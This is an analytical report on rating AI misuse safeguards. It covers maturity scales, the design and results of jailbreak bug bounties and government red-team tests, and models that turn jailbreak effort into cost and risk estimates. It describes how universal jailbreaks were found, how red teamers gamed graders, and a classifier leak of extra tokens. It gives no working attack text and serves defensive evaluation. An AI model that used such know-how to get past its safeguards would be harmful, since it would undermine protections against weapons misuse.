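The lack of a shared scale matters most when someone has to decide quickly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the public release of Anthropic's Fable model, when people feared that users could get around its safeguards and reach its offensive capabilities. Government officials improvised, and the concerns reached the company informally. A shared scale would have given officials and the company a specific claim to dispute, though it wouldn't have settled whether the safeguards were good enough.

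### The average and the lowest score

Anyone who builds a composite level has to choose how to combine the scores. To see how much the choice matters, suppose assessors use the invented scale from earlier to score two invented developers.

| Developer | Prevention | Detection | Access | Response | Governance | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 |
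| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

A has the higher average score, but B's lowest score is higher than A's. To see which measure is more useful, suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak that works on both systems and shares it with a hundred other people. A's excellent monitoring flags the first account quickly, and A bans it. But nobody at A is responsible for repairing the safeguard, so the jailbreak still works for the other hundred people, and A has to catch them one at a time, after each has already received some answers. B may be slower to notice the first account, but the person on duty then follows the procedure and repairs the safeguard for everyone. A's exposure window could last months, while B's might last a few days.

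Averaging the scores lets A's strong detection offset its weak response, but detection is worth much less when nobody fixes the problems it finds. An attacker can exploit the weak response even if A is not weak on average.

The lowest score can mislead too, because a strong layer can compensate for a weak one. The developer with forty vetted laboratories has little prevention but careful access checks, and would be rated as poorly protected if judged by its lowest score. A low score matters most when the weak layer lets attackers bypass the others, or when another layer depends on it. A developer with four 3s and a single 1 also gets the same rating as a developer with five 1s, although the second has far more to fix. It would be sensible for developers to publish all five scores beside the lowest, much as DOE reports each domain separately.

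Averages also have a mathematical problem. The numbers 0 to 3 are ordinal, which means that they put the levels in order but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 0 to 1 might reduce risk far more than the step from 2 to 3. Suppose that the assessors believe this and relabel the levels 0, 5, 8 and 9. The order is the same, and neither developer has changed anything. The averages are now:

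- A: (9 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 8) / 5 = 7
- B: (8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 5 = 8

B has overtaken A only because the labels changed. A's lowest score is now 0 and B's is 8, so B still leads on that measure. It would do so under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order and treats all five dimensions alike. But comparing scores across dimensions still assumes that level 1 in governance is about as bad as level 1 in prevention. A developer with weak classifiers and excellent governance is probably in more danger than one with excellent classifiers and weak governance, yet both could have a lowest score of 1.

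### Paperwork and attack cost

Critics of maturity tiers make a good case that the tiers can reward paperwork. Under C2M2, an organisation can reach level 2 by performing, documenting and funding its practices, and it doesn't have to track whether they work until level 3. DOE says most organisations can complete a self-evaluation in one day, which is enough time to confirm that a procedure exists but hardly enough to test it. An AI developer could similarly earn a high score for a well-documented red-team programme whose members aren't skilled enough to find anything.

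DOE can accept this because it designed C2M2 to help organisations improve, and it never collects their results. An organisation that inflates its score mostly misleads itself. A developer that uses its tier to justify releasing a model has more reason to inflate it. Organisations in other industries have sometimes scored themselves too generously when a good score was worth money.

The more basic objection is that a tier based on practices doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. Two developers could both earn level 3 for prevention on the invented scale by having outside experts attack the whole system before each release, even if the experts got through in 10 hours at one developer and 1,000 at the other. An attacker would care about that difference more than almost anything else.

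It is also unclear whether moving up a tier makes attacks harder. The Frontier Model Forum makes no claim about the ideal combination of biological safeguards, because measuring how well they resist new kinds of attack is still an active area of research. Until those measurements exist, the designers of a scale are ranking practices largely by judgement. They may be right that a developer with a written response procedure responds faster than one without, but they can't yet say by how many hours or days.

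Defining tiers by attacker partly fixes this. If level 2 meant "holds off a lone science graduate with $10,000 for three months", the tier would include a claim about resistance that the developer would have to test. Tiers would then lose much of the simplicity that makes them attractive.

### Making tiers depend on results

A scale based on practices can still be useful if its rules prevent a developer from earning a high tier with documents alone. The first set of rules concerns which evidence counts. For the invented scale, these might be reasonable:

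- A written policy can support level 1 but nothing higher.
- Evidence must come from the product and version that the developer is rating.
- The assessor, not the developer, picks which incidents and accounts to examine.
- A practice without evidence counts as absent.

The last rule is harsh on developers that do good work but keep poor records. Without it, raters would have to accept developers' claims without proof, which would defeat the purpose of collecting evidence.

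Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, make a similar argument about AI assurance in general. They want trust to depend on repeatable evidence that an auditor can check, instead of periodic self-attestation and checklists. Each piece of evidence becomes a pass or a fail, and a failed control can invalidate the claim it supports. They also built a benchmark for comparing assurance frameworks and used it to rate their own framework Level 4, or "posture-ready". Their framework may deserve the rating, but even with strict evidence rules, the rating is less convincing because the same people wrote the scale and awarded the score.

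Outsiders also need to see the evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. Developers could report safeguard tests under the same headings. Existing company ratings, such as the one in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, mostly have to grade what companies promise.

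The second set of rules lets a bad test result cap the tier. On the invented scale, prevention might be capped at level 1 if a red team finds a universal jailbreak within 40 hours, however many classifiers the developer runs. Response might have the same cap if staff fail to contain a staged bypass within two days. If A's outside red team found a universal jailbreak in 20 hours, A's prevention score would fall from 3 to 1, even though A had followed every practice in the table. Google's old level 2 was similar, since a model had to meet its robustness target before release.

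Red-team results should lower a safeguard's maturity tier more easily than they raise it, since a red team that fails to break the safeguard may just have been a poor one.

A cap gives developers a reason to hire mediocre attackers, or none, because a developer that hires the best ones risks losing its tier. The rules therefore need to set minimum standards for the test, including the attackers' skill, hours and access to the system, and to apply the cap to any developer that hasn't run a test that meets them. FAR.AI's set of known jailbreaks could serve as a first test that takes little effort, with skilled human attackers needed for the higher levels.

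The rules also have to specify how a developer regains a lost tier. They should require more than blocking the original jailbreak. A better rule would have the red team return, try variations of that jailbreak, and spend at least as many hours on the repaired system as it took to break the old one.

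## Red-team exercises against the safeguards

A developer can change how long a red team takes to find a universal jailbreak without altering the safeguards. It can choose harder questions or hire less experienced attackers, and if it ends the exercise early enough, nobody will find one. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show these effects well because the company has published the design and results of several exercises. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics that the company uses to generate training examples.

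### Ten forbidden questions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a bug bounty to test prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

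Every red teamer received the same ten forbidden questions and a description of how the safeguards worked. Each had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

To grade the answers, the researchers first asked a model without safeguards each question and turned its answers into a checklist of key information. A grading model counted how many checklist items appeared in the red teamer's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, red teamers learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

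The 183 participants submitted 113 reports, and none got passing answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per person. They calibrated the estimate using the participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

### How the design moves the result

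The same safeguards could have come out of this exercise looking better or worse.

| Choice | Safeguards look stronger | Safeguards look weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Plainly about weapons, like the classifiers' training examples | Close to ordinary science |
| Skill | Newcomers | Specialists who have broken earlier versions |
| Time | Many people for a few hours each | A few people for months |
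| Pay | Small prizes | Large prizes for complete success |
| Access | An ordinary account and no inside information | A description of the safeguards and instant grading of every attempt |
| Bans | Staff close accounts that keep triggering alarms | Every account stays open |
| Grading | Full detail on every question | Partial detail on some questions |
| Stopping rule | A fixed date soon after the start | The exercise runs until someone succeeds |

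Grading may affect the result of such an exercise most. Nine of the 113 reports got passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. Anthropic's rule made these partial successes, but a cut-off of more than six would have made them universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the first paper, uses a similar standard, defining universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently get past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions. By contrast, if an answer had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report would have passed on more than five questions.

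The nine reports probably overstate the danger, because the best-scoring red teamers had mostly exploited the grader. Long answers could earn points for harmless technical detail, and Sharma and colleagues judged many of them much less helpful than their scores suggested. A checklist can also understate the danger, because an answer that covers only 40% of the items fails even if it includes the one step where a beginner would have got stuck.

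The choice of questions also made a large difference. Only four reports contained a successful attack on the most resistant of the ten questions, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered, which excludes many convenient ones.

The percentage of attacks blocked depends even more on which prompts the testers use. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts, a model with no safeguards gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the red teamers had altered the questions so much. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers cut successes roughly thirtyfold. Although 99.5% of the prompts failed against both classifiers, about 84% also failed against the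 model with no safeguards. In a separate automated test on chemical weapons, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on an unguarded model. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training alone, answered 86% of these, compared with 14% of the red teamers' prompts. Better classifiers reduced the 86% to under 5%.

Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two known jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A grader that only checks whether the model refused would count both jailbreaks as equally successful.

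Finally, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Resisting jailbreaks is much easier for a system that refuses nearly half of all requests, so a red-team result means little unless it is reported with the refusal rate.

### Seven days in public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the first paper, reports that 339 people spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours on it.

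In the first five days of the demo, no participant got through all eight questions. Four did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. If the demo had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody got through all eight. On the third day, the company had also announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It is therefore unclear whether the later successes came from the extra time or the prize money.

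Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check with an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers once it spotted a weakness.

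The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions, apparently because the material looked harmful. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. But only four people finished, so a few wrong grades on the last questions could have changed the headline result. The company regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short.

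### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compare bounties on four systems. The "last generation" has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The exchange classifier replaces both with one that classifies the answer together with the request. In the two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the production system, the first stage uses a probe of the model's internal activity, and the second combines that probe with a separate classifier. This system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the last generation.

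A "high-risk vulnerability" in these bounties is an attack that gets passing answers to at least six of eight questions. The last two columns show how many attacks succeeded on all eight and how much production traffic each system refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | All eight questions | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
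| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four complete jailbreaks of the last generation. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. All of these systems refuse a tiny fraction of the requests that the 2025 prototype refused, which is probably the clearest improvement in the series.

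The apparently steady trend in the fourth column rests on small counts and an exercise that changed over time. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red teamers practice questions with their checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also stopped charging attempts against a fixed credit. The practice material and the larger reward should have helped the attackers. Free attempts could have lowered the rate without any change in the safeguards, since people try more approaches that are unlikely to work when they aren't charged for them.

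Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that, despite the zeros in the table, expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. This took substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who saw only the bounty, with more than half a million attempts and no complete jailbreak, would have overestimated the system's resistance to attack.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the production test as the first time Anthropic's method had produced zero universal jailbreaks. The hours and attempts it quotes match the paper, but the test wasn't the first, because the 2025 bounty and the two-stage bounty had also ended without a universal jailbreak. The count of zero also depends on the cut-off for calling a jailbreak universal. The production system's one high-risk vulnerability worked on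 at least six of eight questions, so it would arguably count as universal under the paper's own majority definition.

We can learn little about account bans from these bounties. Anthropic counted only the attempts of participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 9,900 of the 198,000 attempts on the production system. A service that suspends users after repeated alarms would probably have suspended many of those accounts early. The bounty gave red teamers special access, so the result is best read as a measure of the classifiers alone.

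### Who does the attacking

Developers can also choose between very different kinds of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's report on implementing and assessing safeguards describes the options its members use or are exploring, both for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and for models that act on their own.

Internal teams know how the developer built and trained the system, and they can start work long before release. The Forum warns that these teams may share the organisation's blind spots. People who built a classifier tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

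Outsiders found one such blind spot in the 2025 bounty. An apparent universal jailbreak relied on an implementation error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left it out of their count because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a developer making a claim about its whole product should count such a failure, because the user receives the text either way. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for the same reason.

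Contracted red teams bring specialist knowledge, such as biosecurity expertise, and experience with other companies' models. The developer pays them and usually decides what they may attack. Academic and non-profit researchers with special access choose narrower questions and often publish their findings after giving the developer time to respond.

Government testers can get deeper access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations it had never made public, and data on its classifiers. An attack that takes testers six hours with this access might take an outsider much longer. The Forum says many developers deliberately give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the resulting risk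 estimate is cautious. Companies often do the same when they hire people to break into their computer networks, letting them start from inside. A developer that gives testers more access has to vet them more carefully, which leaves fewer testers to choose from.

Bounties give testers less access to the system but involve more of them. They attract people with habits and skills that no single team would have, but the developer has little control over how hard anyone tries. Anthropic has kept a bounty running since the demo. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that in May 2025 the company moved earlier participants to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4. The aims listed in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* include finding universal jailbreaks and testing whether the company's monitoring notices attacks, which matters because a successful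 attack is a much smaller problem if it is detected.

Automated attackers can run day and night, and a developer can repeat the same search after every update. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a document that describes a model's safety tests, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks. That figure doesn't measure how well the searches worked. The company planned to continue them after release and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people reported. Cunningham and colleagues caution that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting their safeguards to those tests, and want people to keep attacking as well.

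In all of these exercises, the defenders can leave the safeguards running and wait for the results. The Forum describes another kind, in which a red team attacks while a blue team monitors the system and tries to stop the attack. Only this kind tests resistance and recovery together. It could show that a jailbreak took 30 hours to find but that staff would have banned the attacker after three. Its results are harder to interpret, though. A blue team that knows an exercise is under way will watch more closely than usual, and if the developer changes its classifiers partway through, the results no longer describe a single system.

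### How long the UK's testers took

AISI has attacked models from most of the leading developers, so its results allow some comparison between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies roughly measured a model's resistance by how long his team at AISI took to get past its safeguards. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40 times for certain kinds of malicious request.

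Part of that gap exists because the team attacked the older model with a public jailbreak, so ten minutes was the time it took to apply an existing method. The seven hours presumably included developing a new one. The improvement still matters, because many real attackers would also start with public jailbreaks. But the newer model's time might also have dropped to ten minutes if someone had published a working jailbreak for it the following week.

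The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours to break. Davies reported a wider gap within one model, which took about five hours to break for biological requests that the developer had worked to block and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An average across a company's products would hide such differences. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Davies credits most of the progress to the money and effort that developers put into specific safeguards, though his team had still broken every model it had tested.

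In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how well the final setup worked.

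The similarity between these six hours and the seven from 2025 doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving. The attacks may have involved different kinds of request, and AISI's team had gained months of experience and better tools. Safeguards and attackers could both have improved a lot while the time stayed about the same.

The accounts of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are harder to reconcile. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks, where the model works through many steps. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, so both accounts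 could be true if it worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. In that case, Anthropic's statement left out a finding that anyone relying on the safeguards would have wanted to know.

Attacks on Fable 5 are harder to grade because, as with biology, another model answers restricted cyber requests, in this case the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A tester who gets a useful-looking answer has to find out which model wrote it, because an answer from Opus 4.8 gives the attacker nothing that the older model didn't already offer.

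For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This standard differs from "universal" because a method that works on only one very dangerous request might still be critical, while a universal method might not be critical if the hundred requests it works on are all trivial. According to eWeek, AISI had no access to the model before its release, so the result also lacks one of the usual outside checks.

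### When nobody gets through

A clean result is more convincing if the same kind of red team has recently broken something similar. Anthropic's bounties partly meet this standard, because red teamers found four complete jailbreaks of the last-generation system in 695,000 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, though, the 198,000 attempts on the production system would have produced only about one complete jailbreak against the old system, with roughly a one in three chance of producing none. The practice questions and larger rewards should have made success more likely, so the evidence for a real improvement is somewhat stronger than this arithmetic suggests, but not overwhelming.

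Developers could make the comparison clearer by including the old system in the new exercise. Red teamers would attack both versions under the same rules, without knowing which was which. If they broke the old one several times and never the new one, it would be hard to attribute the result to weak attackers or unlucky questions. However, half of the effort would go into a system that nobody plans to release.

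Release then exposes the safeguards to far more people than any exercise does. Within days of Fable 5's launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. CNAS notes that the severity was still in dispute weeks later, and that Anthropic described at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If Anthropic is right, its pre-launch result still stands, because the testers had been looking for universal jailbreaks. A developer that tests only for universal jailbreaks should expect outsiders to find narrow ones, and should decide beforehand how many it can tolerate and how dangerous they may be.

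Attackers also improve their methods over time. In February 2026, a month after the paper on the production system, AISI announced an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, using only the models' responses. A red team working in January could not have used a method published in February, however many hours it had. Davies said his team had answered each advance in defence with a more sophisticated attack, and he expected this to continue wherever determined attackers have a reason to try.

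Defenders also learn from these exercises, so they can be disappointed when no attack succeeds. The attacks that got past the last-generation classifiers led directly to the exchange classifier. Without a successful attack, the developer has no new weakness to repair and has to decide whether to pay for more testing. The way the testing hours were distributed can inform that decision. The 1,736 hours on the production system could mean 17 people working about 100 hours each or 170 people working about ten. Only the smaller group would have had time to find a jailbreak like the one that took 100 hours against the exchange classifier.

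## Turning red-team results into estimates of cost and risk

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that a red teamer needed 100 hours to find a jailbreak. That much work would deter someone who is merely curious, but might not deter someone who has set aside a year. AISI describes two missing pieces: a measure of how well safeguards work, and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues works through one way to supply both.

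### From hours to expected harm

The hypothetical developer in the safety case argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold T, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year. A developer whose framework uses only "high" or "low" risk therefore has to define those levels numerically first.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps to causing harm, and red teamers try to get as many answered as they can, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, and uses these curves to estimate cost and risk.

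The developer leaves accounts open during this work, but tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer then merges the curves and extends them beyond the point where the red team stopped.

Clymer and colleagues next use what they call an uplift model to calculate how much risk the assistant adds. Yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from one success, times the average chance of success. Only projects of more than two weeks count as attempts, and the attackers are novices with under $30,000. The chance of success rises with the time spent, and some people give up sooner than others.

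In this calculation, safeguards protect people only by wasting the attacker's time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker gets answered, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time they spend getting r requests past the safeguards. p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. The formula means that an attacker reaches the same chance of success as they would without safeguards, but later.

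As a made-up example, suppose a novice can use three answers a day, and the red team's curve shows that each answer takes 2 hours and 40 minutes of jailbreaking. Each eight-hour day of real work then requires another eight hours of jailbreaking, so the project takes twice as long. The last column below therefore gives the chance that an attacker who didn't need to jailbreak would have after half the time.

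| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with no safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

The assistant adds 0.73 successes a year without safeguards (0.86 minus 0.13) and 0.21 with them. If the developer had set its threshold at the harm from 0.25 extra successes a year, or one every four years, it could release the assistant only with the safeguards.

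The shape of the red team's curve matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose instead that the red team takes 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, after which every request gets through immediately. The attacker then loses about two and a half weeks in total, instead of half the project, even though 100 hours is far longer than 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the chances of success rise evenly between the points in the example, the expected number of successes is about 0.7 a year. The assistant adds more than 0.5 of those, so it fails the threshold unless the developer repairs the safeguard quickly enough to make the attacker start again.

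### Which inputs come from measurement

Only one of the inputs comes directly from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by tests of its capabilities |
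| Useful requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |

Whether an assistant passes can easily depend on the experts' guesses. If the experts in the example had guessed 200 attempts instead of 100, the assistant would add 0.42 successes a year and fail, with the same safeguards and the same red-team results. People who plan such attacks hide them, so there is little data to show which number is right.

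The baseline is also debatable. It is the world without this developer's assistant, which may still include other companies' assistants. A competitor's poorly protected model can therefore make the developer's assistant appear to add less risk, as can also happen under Google's residual-risk rules.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but say all can be made conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time, so the calculation would leave out the added risk if the assistant also encouraged more people to try.

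The formula also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order however long the jailbreaking takes. If safeguards quadrupled that time in the example, the formula would give the three-month attackers a chance of about 0.05%, half of what they would have without the assistant, but real attackers would stop using the assistant instead. A developer that didn't correct for this would credit its safeguards with preventing harm that attackers could cause without the assistant, and in its estimate that credit could offset real uplift for the most patient attackers.

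Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the range of results, because a single figure would look far more certain than the guesses behind it. Making every guess cautious doesn't solve this problem, because it can lead to false alarms and restrictions on safe assistants.

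### Watching the estimate after release

In the safety case, the red team keeps working for months at a time after release. It searches the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might. The developer updates its risk estimate as results arrive. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

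To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. Attackers start at random times, and those partway through a project when the jailbreak appears keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. With the example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left two months to spare.

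The three-month figure depends on the guessed inputs, and the one-month figure is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract new attackers, which would shrink the margin. Clymer and colleagues say the developer probably couldn't respond in time to harm that takes only a few days or a few requests to cause, and they don't resolve that case.

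### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* avoids most of these guesses because it estimates only what it costs to find a jailbreak, not the harm that results.

In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attack variants. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500. They tried each variant on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A variant first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others. The testers tried the variants that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for that domain. FAR.AI called a variant universal if it worked on at least 75% of them in at least one domain.

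| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost per find, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be chance. A newer model isn't necessarily harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although the ten that expert guidance had found for biology in Grok 4.3 disappeared.

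Some of FAR.AI's publicity claims more than its data support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of the two searches together and counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Many of these could be near-duplicates, which is why the technical report includes a correction for them.

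The biology results also depend on an imperfect automatic grader. When people checked 600 of its grades, they found it had missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't be that even, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 cleared the bar. But the grader could have missed some universal jailbreaks, so the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the other zeros.

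### How the price is calculated

The averages in the table are simply the money spent on random search divided by the number of finds. Appendix B of the technical report estimates something closer to an attacker's problem, which is the expected cost of finding and confirming one universal jailbreak. It multiplies four quantities:

1. the price of one attempt, based on the text processed and the provider's rates;
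2. the average number of attempts spent on each candidate attack;
3. the number of candidates the attacker goes through before one succeeds;
4. a correction that raises the cost if the successful candidates are variations on one idea.

The correction is there because ten versions of the same trick are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated tricks.

The second quantity depends on how the attacker works. A careful attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Confirming that a remaining candidate is universal takes 103 attempts, including the first eight, which is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85% with reasonable confidence. If one candidate in ten passes the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate. An attacker who skips the check makes 103 attempts per candidate.

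This choice alone changes the estimated price by a factor of roughly five to eleven. For chemical requests on Grok 4.5, the estimate is $102 with the check and $719 without it. For cyber requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $581 with the check and about $6,200 without it.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* shows that such changes don't affect the ranking of models, but they do affect the ranking of domains. Cyber was the cheapest domain on Grok 4.5 by the simple average, at $24. In Appendix B it is the most expensive of the four where random search succeeded, at $206. A developer using these prices to decide which domain to fix first would get opposite answers from the two methods.

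All the prices exclude labour and are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What finding nothing can prove

Testing produced no finds for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost could not be divided by the number of finds. The "over $14,200" figure instead comes from the rule of three, a standard statistical rule.

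Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so if all n trials fail, the tester can be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. One success takes 1/p trials on average, so this bound on p implies an average of at least about n/3 trials. If each trial costs c, the expected cost of one success is at least about cn/3.

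If a tester runs 1,000 trials at $12 each and all of them fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%. An attacker would then need at least 333 trials on average, costing about $4,000, while the tester has spent $12,000. The lower bound is always about a third of the tester's spending, so showing by this method that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million requires spending about $3 million.

The same rule applies to hours of testing. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a complete jailbreak. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a complete jailbreak would take at least 579 hours on average.

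A low upper bound on the success rate can still allow many working jailbreaks. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all failed, the true success rate could still be just under 0.3%, which would leave nearly 300,000 combinations that work.

The bound also applies to the average attacker, so some would succeed for less. The technical report states with 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500. If twenty attackers each spent $1,500, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded.

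Finally, the figure is $14,200 wherever random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the formula includes each model's own price per attempt, so it can't be used to tell which of the unbroken models is stronger.

### Attackers who learn from failure

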